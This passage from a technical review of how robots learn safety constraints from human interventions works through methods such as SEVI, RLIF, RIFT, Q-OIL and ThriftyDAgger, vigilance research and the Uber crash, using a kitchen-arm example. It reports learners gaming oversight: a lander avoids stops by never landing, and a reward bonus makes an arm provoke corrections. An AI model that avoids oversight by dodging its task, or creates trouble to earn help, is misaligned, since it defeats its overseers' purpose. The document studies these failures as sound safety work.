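Here $\nu$ is the strength of the evidence behind the estimate $m$, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much the observations vary. Suppose two actions, one with a familiar knife and one with the peeler, both have $m = -2.2$ (a risk of 10%), $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\nu$ is 10 for the knife and 1 for the peeler, the uncertainties are 0.1 and 1. SEVI replaces an action if its risk or uncertainty is too high. In its test on a real robot, the limits were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so SEVI would allow the action with the knife and replace the one with the peeler.

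In that test, an arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. It trained in three separate sessions of three hours each. The table gives averages per session:

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 56 | 71% |
| Critic that estimates risk only | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

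Both critics used the same recovery policy, so the difference in their results comes from when each one intervened. SEVI had 32 unsafe events with its uncertainty check switched off, which suggests that the check accounts for most of the improvement. On two simulated tasks, the reductions compared with the risk-only critic were smaller, at 30% and 13%.

The critic is still unreliable in new surroundings. It recognised 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Similar changes happen every day in a family kitchen. Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that violations will stop, and the events they counted endangered a circuit board rather than a person.

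A critic also needs many violations to learn from. When Feldman and colleagues trained one on the same 25 crashes that had been enough for their region, the quadcopter still collided in 50% of flights, barely better than the original 52%.

### Corrections that rule out wrong constraints

A person who nudges a robot arm to the left gives more information than one who presses stop, because the direction shows which way is safer. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of the nudge, not its force.

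Their robots use model predictive control (MPC), which means that the robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan $\xi$ must satisfy a constraint of the form

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0.$$

The engineers choose the features $\phi$, which for the kitchen arm might describe the speed of the knife and its closeness to a hand. The robot has to learn the $r$ weights $\theta$. It starts with a box that contains every combination of weights the engineers consider possible, and follows these steps:

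1. It plans with the weights at the centre of the remaining possibilities. More exactly, this is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside them.
2. A person watches and nudges the robot if its motion looks risky.
3. The software discards all weights under which the nudge would have made the plan worse, counting both safety and progress on the task. It also discards all weights under which the plan was already unsafe.

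Because each cut goes through the centre, it removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the remaining volume. This limits the number of corrections. If the box has volume $V_0$ and the acceptable weights include a ball of radius $\rho$, the robot finds acceptable weights within

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\tau_r \rho^r / V_0)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions. In one test, the robot was a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, a box measuring 8 by 8 and a radius of 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16. (Xie and colleagues print 17.28, which leaves out the factor $\tau_2 = \pi$.) In 50 runs, the pendulum needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

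A simulated two-jointed arm with five weights needed 25 to 30 corrections, below its limit of 69. The limit rises quickly with the number of weights, and would be about 1,400 for 20 weights with the same range for each. The researchers also taught a real arm to carry and pour water with a few tens of corrections.

The procedure can also detect that the right weights were outside the box from the start. In that case, the remaining possibilities shrink towards the edge of the box. If their centre is very close to an edge after $K - 1$ corrections, the procedure reports a failure instead of using the constraint. Xie and colleagues tested this check on the pendulum by limiting both weights to 0.8 when one of the true values was 1. The procedure stopped after seven corrections and reported the failure.

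This test assumes that correct weights exist outside the box. If the engineers left out a feature, such as whether the object is sharp, there may be no correct weights, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

A more serious weakness is that the software never restores discarded weights. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real corrections are unreliable. The proof allows for some randomness by assuming that corrections are right on average, but the software makes each cut from a single nudge. If each of 12 nudges had an independent 5% chance of pointing the wrong way, the chance that all 12 were right would be 54%.

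Late corrections are particularly harmful. The software treats every correction as if the robot were still safe when the person made it, so it discards every weight under which the current plan was unsafe. If the mother pushes the arm away after the blade has touched the child's sleeve, the arm may learn that touching the sleeve was acceptable. She should use the emergency stop instead, but this procedure only restarts the robot after a stop and does not learn from the stop.

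### Rules that an AI agent writes after a mishap

One event can be enough if the robot's software can work out what went wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, gave control of several robots to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. The agent practises a task, examines the results and revises its code and notes. The underlying language model does not change. Three mishaps on real robots led to lasting rules:

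| Mishap | Rule |
|---|---|
| A wheeled robot turned on the spot, and the back of its base pushed a cabinet | Before every base movement, check the whole area that the base will sweep |
| The robot lifted a bucket while squatting, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot | Stand up before lifting |
| A table-mounted arm took up an unusual posture, and its elbow hit a camera | Use only natural postures and keep the arm away from the cameras |

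The rule about the swept area applies to every base movement and every obstacle, whereas a region around the one flagged state would have covered only similar turns beside the same cabinet. The agent also applied the camera rule to a new case when it refused to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed about 1 centimetre from the camera. It asked the operator to move the banana.

This breadth depends on a correct diagnosis. After the bucket incident, it was the operator who suggested standing up first. If the agent had attributed the incident to the bucket's weight, it might have refused heavy buckets and continued to overload its wrist with light ones. The evidence is anecdotal because Huang and colleagues describe these cases without measuring how often the rules prevented a repeat, and they report no equivalent of Feldman and colleagues' miss rate.

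The form of the rule matters too. In Alt's experiments, AI models often identified a hazard and went ahead anyway, so a written note such as "be careful with knives" may have little effect. A function that checks the swept area before each movement works whether or not the model accounts for the hazard, as long as every program calls it.

Two of the three mishaps were collisions, which would be too dangerous with a kitchen arm holding a knife. But an agent could infer the same kind of rule when a father rejects a proposed motion, especially if he explains why. The parents could then read the rule and correct it before the arm uses it.

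### What safe demonstrations can add

Engineers can also infer a constraint without any bad events, as in the DEMONSTRATE method described earlier. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the same logic to robots whose movements are too complex to write as equations.

One method first trains a model of how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations. It then varies the demonstrator's actions slightly inside the model. If a variation would have earned more reward, the method treats it as unsafe, because the demonstrator presumably avoided it for a reason. This produces examples of unsafe behaviour that no robot ever carried out.

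In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the real obstacles averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.43, even though its data included possibly unsafe runs. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one, but a four-legged robot still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

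The results depend on how good the demonstrations are. In a simpler test with a single boundary at −3, the researchers placed it at −2.98 for one robot, but at −2.05 for another whose demonstrations were further from optimal. The method also needs a known reward, and nobody has a formula for everything a father cares about when he puts away the dishes. It can find a rule only if breaking that rule would have earned the demonstrator more reward. Putting a knife in the toy box would not save the father any time, so his demonstrations contain no evidence that it is forbidden.

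The amount of data needed differs enormously. This table assumes that the kitchen arm produces one usable danger event per day:

| Method | Data in the examples above | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Region around flagged states | 25 events for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1% | 25 days, or 14 weeks |
| Safety critic | 6,034 violations in Bresa | 16.5 years |
| Directional corrections | About 12 for two weights, 25 to 30 for five | 2 to 4 weeks |
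| Rules written by an agent | One event per rule | 1 day |
| Safe demonstrations only | 50,000 recorded steps for each walking or running robot | 83 minutes at ten steps per second |

A single family therefore cannot train a critic from its own interventions. The manufacturer could train one for contact forces in simulation, since simulators handle those fairly well. It could then use the family's stops to define a region specific to that kitchen. Rules are most useful for rare events with an obvious cause.

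### Making the robot obey

The simplest way to make the arm obey the constraint is a veto, where software checks each proposed action and refuses the forbidden ones. Huang and colleagues' robots have fixed checks of this kind, which refuse any command that would move the arm outside the workspace or exceed a joint's limits. These checks did not stop the turn into the cabinet, so they do not replace learned rules.

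A veto only holds the arm still, so the arm enters the unsafe set without moving if the child reaches towards the knife. A rule that forbids every action within the set would then keep the knife beside the child's hand. The constraint must therefore allow movements that lead out of the set.

Another option is to replace the forbidden action with a safer one. The blocker in the Atari experiments did this with fixed substitutes, while Bresa and SEVI use recovery policies. SEVI's policy for the USB task learned from 200 recordings in which people steered the arm away from a near-failure. The arm may switch back and forth between the recovery policy and the task policy near the edge of the unsafe set, as the first moves it out and the second moves it straight back in. Shithil and Liu saw this early in training, and it became rarer as the task policy improved.

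A backup controller looks further ahead. In the version that Feldman and colleagues built, the quadcopter follows its normal controller until its planned path enters the region. It then steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight, follows it for a while and returns to its task. They compared this with other ways of using the same 25 crashes, in 50 simulated flights for each method:

| Method | Flights that ended in a collision |
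|---|---|
| Original controller | 52% |
| Backup controller | 14% |
| Region as a hard constraint on every plan | 32% |
| Region as a penalty | 30% |
| Safety critic with a recovery policy | 50% |

The hard constraint did worse than the backup controller because a quadcopter that always avoids the region takes different routes from the ones the region is based on. It crashed mostly at the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. The 10% miss rate did not apply to these crashes, because it concerned the original controller's mistakes. The backup controller keeps the original behaviour until an alarm goes off, so the alarm remains calibrated until then.

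The kitchen arm could have the same problem. If a constraint bars it from carrying knives over the part of the counter where the parents have stopped it, it might instead carry them across the aisle where the child walks. Engineers therefore need to watch for new kinds of near-misses after they enforce a constraint, even if the old kind has disappeared.

The arm must also react before it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, so the check has to allow for the arm's stopping distance and the person's movement, as the separation formula does.

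### When the region is too wide

All of these precautions make the unsafe set larger, and an arm that avoids too much cannot put away the dishes. In the example with nine stops, suppose the counter measures 150 by 60 centimetres. The region covers at most 8% of the counter with a radius of 5 centimetres, but could cover more than 80% with a radius of 40 centimetres. A single unusual stop could make most of the counter off limits to knives.

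Part of the problem in this example is that the software records where the knife is but not where the hand is, so it treats the counter as off limits even when nobody is in the kitchen. If the state describes the knife's position relative to the nearest hand, the same nine stops produce an off-limits region that moves with the person. Feldman and colleagues assume an unsafe set that stays in one place, but suggest a similar change of viewpoint so that a robot could learn to avoid flying under any table, not just a particular one.

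Rare false alarms can also interrupt many safe trips. Suppose the software checks the arm ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. A 20-second trip includes 200 checks, so if the errors are independent, the software will interrupt about 18% of safe trips. SEVI wrongly flagged 9% of safe runs in the USB task under changed conditions. At that rate, an arm that handles 50 items a day would stop needlessly four or five times a day, and might leave the knives in the dishwasher, where the child could reach them.

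Before enforcing a region, engineers can replay a week of uneventful recordings and count how many jobs it would have stopped. If it would have stopped too many, they can add more safe recordings or describe the states better, without accepting more missed dangers. They can also raise the accepted miss rate. Raising it from 10% to 20% would reopen most of the counter immediately but allow the arm to miss twice as many of the dangers the parents would have flagged. The manufacturer should tell the parents about that choice, since their child bears the risk.

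## Training the robot's own behaviour on interventions

Checking a constraint with software outside the policy does not change which motions the policy proposes. If the kitchen arm's policy tends to carry knives past the child, it may propose that motion every evening, and the check has to block it each time, because the arm will carry out any proposal the check misses.

Engineers can also use the interventions to train the policy itself, so that people rarely need to step in. The arm then wastes less time on refused motions. But nobody can find and inspect a 20-centimetre limit in a neural network's weights, and a policy that keeps learning may forget what the interventions taught it, as the Pong agents did.

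### Penalise the mistake or store the correction

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the action just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other action. There is no reward for the task itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour that collects as few penalties as possible.

The reasoning is that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a self-driving car would hit something. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. If the intervention is penalised instead, the same backward calculation that a safety critic uses also lowers the value of the steps leading up to it, so the car can learn to avoid the emergency altogether. In the experiments, this method worked two to three times as well on average as the best methods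 that copy corrections. It depends on people intervening more often when the robot behaves worse.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that stores human corrections as training data. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practises, a person can take over with a hand controller, and the system trains on a mixture of demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. A classifier gives a reward only when the task is complete.

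After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on real robot arms, the policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, which included assembling a computer motherboard and flipping an object in a pan. They succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

HIL-SERL rewards the robot only for finishing the task. It records a takeover that protects a child's fingers in the same way as one that improves the grip on a plate. During training, the system still relies on two safeguards outside the policy, the person and a separate low-level controller. The controller must be safe enough for the robot to try random actions.

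Newer work builds on these two methods. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several systems that use human interventions to fine-tune vision-language-action models, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real manipulation tasks.

### Avoiding stops by avoiding the job

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa trained a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon. A program acting as the overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The craft trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

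Their explanation is geometric. For each policy, let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time the robot spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The values of $d$ for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the overseer intervenes, the intervention rate is

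$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The intervention rate is a weighted sum, so the policies with the lowest rate always make up one face of the polytope. This face can be a corner, an edge or something larger. Training a robot to avoid interventions moves it towards the face but does not favour any point on it over another.

In a kitchen example, the arm has picked up a knife and makes one decision, whether to carry it past the child, carry it round the child, or hold still. A policy assigns these actions probabilities that add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle with one action at each corner. The father always stops the arm from going past the child and never stops the other two actions. The intervention rate therefore equals the probability of going past the child, and it is zero along the whole edge between "go round" and "hold still". Along that edge, the share of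 knives the arm puts away ranges from all to none.

RLIF's learning algorithm also favours varied behaviour, so the robot in this example would settle in the middle of the edge and put away half the knives.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face, which here is as large as it can be. If the father also stopped the arm for standing idle, the face would shrink to the corner where the arm goes round the child, and the robot could learn the task just by avoiding stops.

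But his stops would then no longer be good evidence of danger. Stops made only for danger are more useful for learning a safety constraint, but the kitchen arm learns less about the job from them, so it has to learn the job from something else. A reward for each knife it puts in the drawer would be enough, because the arm would earn nothing by holding still. Pronovost and colleagues study the harder case, in which engineers have no such reward.

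### Staying close to a policy that already knows the job

Their remedy is to start from a prior policy, for example one trained on demonstrations, and to charge the robot for departing from it. They call this residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\omega$ sets the price of that difference. For a single decision, the best policy is

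$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

When $\omega$ is very small, the arm drops the action that the father stops and keeps the proportions of the others:

| Action | Prior policy | Avoiding stops only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the knife past the child | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry it round the child | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Hold still | 10% | 50% | 20% |

If the arm always takes its most likely action, as the policies did in the tests, it now goes round the child every time. If the prior had chosen "hold still" 40% of the time and "go round" 10%, RIFT would raise "hold still" to 80%. The prior has to contain some knowledge of the task, which Pronovost and colleagues confirmed with a prior trained only on the intervention signal. That prior landed in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed the rate.

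They also prove that the best policy under their objective causes fewer interventions than the prior, unless the prior already causes as few as possible. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its preference for varied behaviour can raise the intervention rate if weighted too heavily.

RIFT still relies on a penalty, though. At $\omega = 0.2$, the arm in the example would go past the child in about 0.7% of trips, or once every 15 days if it puts away ten knives a day. The experiments used an $\omega$ of 0.01 or less, which makes this share practically zero under the formula, but a trained network only approximates the formula.

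The comparison between the two methods covers many kinds of imperfect supervision. These are the success rates on the lunar lander:

| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 62% to 66% | 99% |
| Every stop comes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Every stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| The overseer misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| A needless stop occurs in 80% of otherwise good runs | 47% | 92% |
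| A needless stop occurs in 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT also did better on simulated walking and running robots. The gap was widest when the overseer tolerated large mistakes and the prior was good. RLIF did well too when the overseer stopped almost every deviation from the best behaviour.

Needless stops hurt RIFT more than missed stops do, because each stop ends the run and the learner gets no data on what would have happened next. A missed stop only weakens the training signal in a simulator, but in the kitchen it may also let the knife reach the child.

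In some of the lander tests, the overseer stopped the craft only because of its horizontal movement. With RIFT, the craft usually landed, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, a danger the overseer's stops did not cover.

Recording a stop incorrectly can also ruin the training. If the software treats a stop as the end of the task, the learner estimates zero reward after it and learns to avoid stops above all else. In one lander test, this made the success rate collapse even though the stops carried no penalty. The software should treat a stop as an interruption and still estimate the value of what would have followed.

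All the overseers in this study were programs. The standard training run had 2.5 million steps, so a person overseeing one on a real arm at ten steps per second would have to watch for about 69 hours.

### Rewarding the correction but not the trouble before it

RLIF and RIFT can learn from a stop button alone, so they make little use of what a person does after taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues found in their data on human supervisors that many corrections are poor, so they wanted to use the corrections without copying them faithfully. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward for each corrective action, which encourages the robot to try what the person tried. As takeovers become rare, fewer of the training examples carry a bonus, and the robot again learns mainly from the task reward.

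A bonus like this can backfire. Suppose the arm can bring a plate straight to the shelf in three actions, or catch it on the rack and need five, the third of which is the mother's correction. The plate earns a reward of 1 on arrival, the discount is 0.9 per action, and the correction earns a bonus of 0.5. With a single critic, the bonus spreads back to the actions that led to the correction:

| Action | Value with one critic | Value with two critics |
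|---|---|---|
| Start straight towards the shelf | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Start towards the rack, where the plate will catch | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Make the mother's correction once the plate has caught | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The arm with one critic prefers to get the plate caught, because the mother then comes to help. In this example, any bonus above about 0.19 causes this preference.

Q-OIL prevents it with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, adds the bonus $b$ for a corrective action but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

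$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction but not of anything before it. In a simple grid world, the version with one critic overestimated the value of every square it had visited and got stuck, while the version with two critics reached the goal. On simulated arms, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the single-critic version failed at the high end of that range.

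Q-OIL also did better than its competitors when people supervised the training. Four participants supervised two simulated tasks, and neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned them in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. One person supervised all the training on three tasks with a real arm, including unbuttoning a shirt. On these, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

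Two further tests started from a pretrained vision-language-action model on a robot with two arms. Here the strongest competitor combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections:

| Task | Success, competitor | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, competitor | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 | 50% of 30 | 25.2% | 18.1% |
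| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% of 10 | 70% of 10 | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result is convincing, but with ten attempts per method, the difference in the coffee task could easily be chance.

These gains are in completing the task, but Q-OIL leaves a gap in safety because it doesn't penalise a motion for making the person step in. In the plate example, the rack route loses value only because it takes two actions longer. If the arm swings a knife close to the child and the mother quickly guides it on to the drawer, the arm loses hardly any time, so the dangerous swing keeps almost all its value. The arm would need a separate penalty or constraint for the swing.

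### Fifteen minutes of training on real robots

A takeover can show the robot both what to do and what to avoid. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train a network to give a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot action they overruled. Steps without a takeover get their values from the steps that follow. The policy favours actions with high values and partly copies the person. Training needs no task reward.

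They used this method to teach a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor using only its camera images. The person supervised 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes, and the whole session took less than 15 minutes. The researchers then ran 20 trials of each of four tests, and compared the results with a policy that simply copied about 2,000 steps of human driving:

| Test | Copying only | Learning from takeovers |
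|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Get past fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Get past a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop when someone suddenly appears, then drive on | 60% | 100% |

The copying policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. During the takeover training, the robot had got itself into awkward positions and the person had shown it how to get out.

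This is very little supervision for a robot that starts with no training, but the results are far from proof of safety. The robot failed 2 of its 20 trials with a walking person, where failure meant a collision or getting stuck. Even 20 successful emergency stops in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

### When the block is gone

If training has changed the policy itself, the arm should stay safe after the engineers switch off the block that protected people during training. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, using a simulated point that moves around a square. The square has a circular danger zone in the middle, with a smaller, more hazardous core. The starting points and targets lie outside the zone, but the direct path between them often runs through it.

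Their agent uses goal-conditioned learning. It receives a target and estimates how likely each action is to get it there. When it ends up somewhere else, it treats the run as a good example of how to reach that place. It also counts the run as evidence against the actions it took for the original target, which earlier methods of this kind did not do.

The researchers tried two ways of blocking unsafe moves during training: the software either replaced the move with the best safe one or left the agent where it was. They also tried a training label that set an unsafe move's chance of success to zero, alone and with each kind of block. They then switched off the blocks and the label and ran 5,000 tests for each version.

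Agents trained with almost all versions of the new method still reached their targets and had learned to go around the core. Two earlier methods that learn only by imitating their own runs benefited when the software had substituted safe moves, but their agents reached their targets less accurately. These methods did worse when the software had held the agents in place, perhaps because the agents then imitated runs spent pushing against the block.

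The result shows that safe behaviour can continue after the blocking stops, at least when the danger zone never moves and the software recognises every unsafe move. In a home, a child moves around and a parent supervising the robot misses things. The tests also measured policies at the end of training, so an agent that keeps learning might still forget the safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and suggest running such a learner under a safety check that stays on.

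A second experiment tested whether the agent could learn a rule about the order of events. The agent had to travel between two opposite corners of the square through a third corner, and its direction determined which one. No single move breaks this rule, so the software checked whole runs and labelled those that broke it as failures. The agent learned the rule more reliably than two reward-based methods that received a delayed penalty. A reviewer could similarly label a whole evening as a failure if it ended with a knife handle over the edge of the counter.

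For the kitchen arm, it makes sense to train the policy and keep the block. The manufacturer can still see what the policy has learned by counting how often the block stops a proposed motion.

That count can be misleading if the policy and the block were trained on the same stops. Suppose the untrained policy proposes 100 dangerous motions in every 100,000, of which the block catches 90 and misses 10. Training the policy on the 90 might reduce that kind of motion to 1. The parents would see the arm halt once instead of 90 times, but 10 dangerous motions would still get through. To reduce those, the engineers need examples of dangers that the block does not detect.

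## Handing the watching over from people to an automatic monitor

Training the policy on interventions makes dangerous proposals rarer, which makes the overseer's job harder. Suppose the kitchen arm proposes 500 motions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A parent who watches everything sees a dangerous proposal every other day. Once training has cut the rate to one in 100,000, the parent sees one every 200 days. Attention fades when dangerous proposals become this rare, but each one is also more valuable, because by Saunders and colleagues' formula, collecting the same number now takes a hundred times as much watching.

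Dangerous situations are rare, so people watching for them get bored and tired. An automatic monitor, such as a blocker or a safety critic, avoids this problem. Engineers still have to find out whether it is good enough to replace a person, but they have few dangerous cases to test it on.

### How well people watch for rare events

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on vigilance back to 1948, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

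People may miss more signals because they get worse at telling them from the background, because they want more evidence before they speak up, or because they have stopped looking. Researchers still dispute how much each cause contributes.

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of searches for common and rare targets, drawn from 29 publications, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In such experiments, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well, but they were more reluctant to report one. The true effect may be smaller, because the least precise studies tended to report the largest shifts, which is a possible sign of publication bias.

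The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A parent gets similar feedback each time the arm puts a knife away safely.

Some of these misses come from mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether their minds had wandered. People were more likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 10% of trials than in 50%, and mind wandering explained most of the difference in most analyses. The task was much simpler than judging a kitchen scene, but a parent's mind can also wander while they look straight at the arm.

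Training does not stop people from missing rare events. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners miss rare targets, and that drivers are less likely to notice a road hazard when hazards become rare.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts found as large a share of the cancers after reading 200 women's mammograms without a long break as they did at the start, and they raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

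These experts worked at their own pace, took breaks when they wanted and had to make a decision about every woman, whereas the parent has to keep up with the arm and acts only when something looks wrong. Cancer was equally rare throughout, so the study does not test whether rarity causes misses. It does suggest that parents would do better reviewing a batch of recorded motions in the evening, answering yes or no for each, than standing by with a stop button. Although this review can't stop a knife, it can supply labels.

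### When a person is the last safeguard

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On this trip she spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

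The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The car's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. It then sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

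Uber had therefore weakened the automatic safeguards and relied on a person who was not looking. The maker of the kitchen arm should keep the automatic force and distance limits active even while a parent is watching.

Attentive experts can be slow too. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites research in which expert airport tower controllers took on average between 14 and 204 seconds to detect abnormal events. A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 7 metres in 14 seconds. Controllers have far more to watch than one arm, so the times do not carry over directly. But Homendy also writes that when something has repeatedly gone as expected, people find it harder to notice when it doesn't, and this does apply to watching an arm.

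Crutchfield, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Eye-Tracking Technology to Explore the Visual Scanning Practices*, recorded the eye movements of 15 instructors and 12 working controllers in realistic simulations. They ranked the instructors by how quickly they detected events such as a smoking engine or birds. The high-ranked and low-ranked instructors did not differ reliably in how often or how long they fixed their gaze. A camera that checks whether a parent is facing the arm may therefore be a poor way to tell whether the parent would notice a danger.

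### Calling the person only when needed

Full-time watching makes sense while danger is common and the robot is new. Later, the robot can call for help when it needs it. An early system of this kind was ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*. It hands control to a person when either of two scores is high:

- **Novelty.** Several copies of the policy learn from different samples of the person's demonstrations. If they disagree about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
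- **Risk.** A learned function estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task, and the risk is one minus that estimate.

The person chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that the same percentage of the robot's past states exceeds it.

Ten volunteers tested ThriftyDAgger with three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg. The robots completed the task 9.2 times per session on average when ThriftyDAgger decided when to call a volunteer, compared with 5.1 times when the volunteers watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, the volunteers also stepped in less often (7.9 times instead of 10.6) and could play a card-matching game between calls.

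Calling a person only for selected motions also makes danger less rare among the motions they watch. Suppose one in 1,000 of the arm's motions is dangerous, and the arm calls a parent for 1% of motions, including nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Then 9% of calls involve danger, which is often enough for the parent to expect it. But the other tenth of the dangerous motions go ahead with nobody watching.

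As Gao and colleagues noted, ThriftyDAgger's risk score covers task failure, so a kitchen arm would need a safety critic instead. The budget is also a problem because it reflects how often the person is willing to help. If the arm became ten times as dangerous, the software would raise its thresholds at the next recalculation and go back to calling for help about as often as before. A threshold based on an accepted miss rate, like Feldman and colleagues' radius, would avoid this.

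### An agent that decides when to step in

The module in UniIntervene, which steers a stalled arm back to a promising position, learns before the robot starts practising and then stays fixed. In October 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues presented a successor, UniIntervene++, which keeps learning while the robot does. Its intervention agent repeatedly chooses who controls the arm next:

- the policy that is still learning the task
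- a correction routine that steers the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration
- a program that combines ready-made movements, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again

The agent learns from the task reward, minus penalties for using either kind of help and for taking a long time. A person can override everything.

If the helpers always stepped in, nobody would know how good the policy had become, so the software reserves periods in which the policy works without automated help. The policy passes a period if it makes enough progress and stays close enough to the demonstrated path. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and a safety failure or a large deviation shortens it.

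Lin and colleagues compared four methods on a real arm, with tasks such as inserting a USB connector and folding a towel. One of them, AutoSERL, automates recovery with a single demonstration. The table gives averages over five tasks:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
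| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

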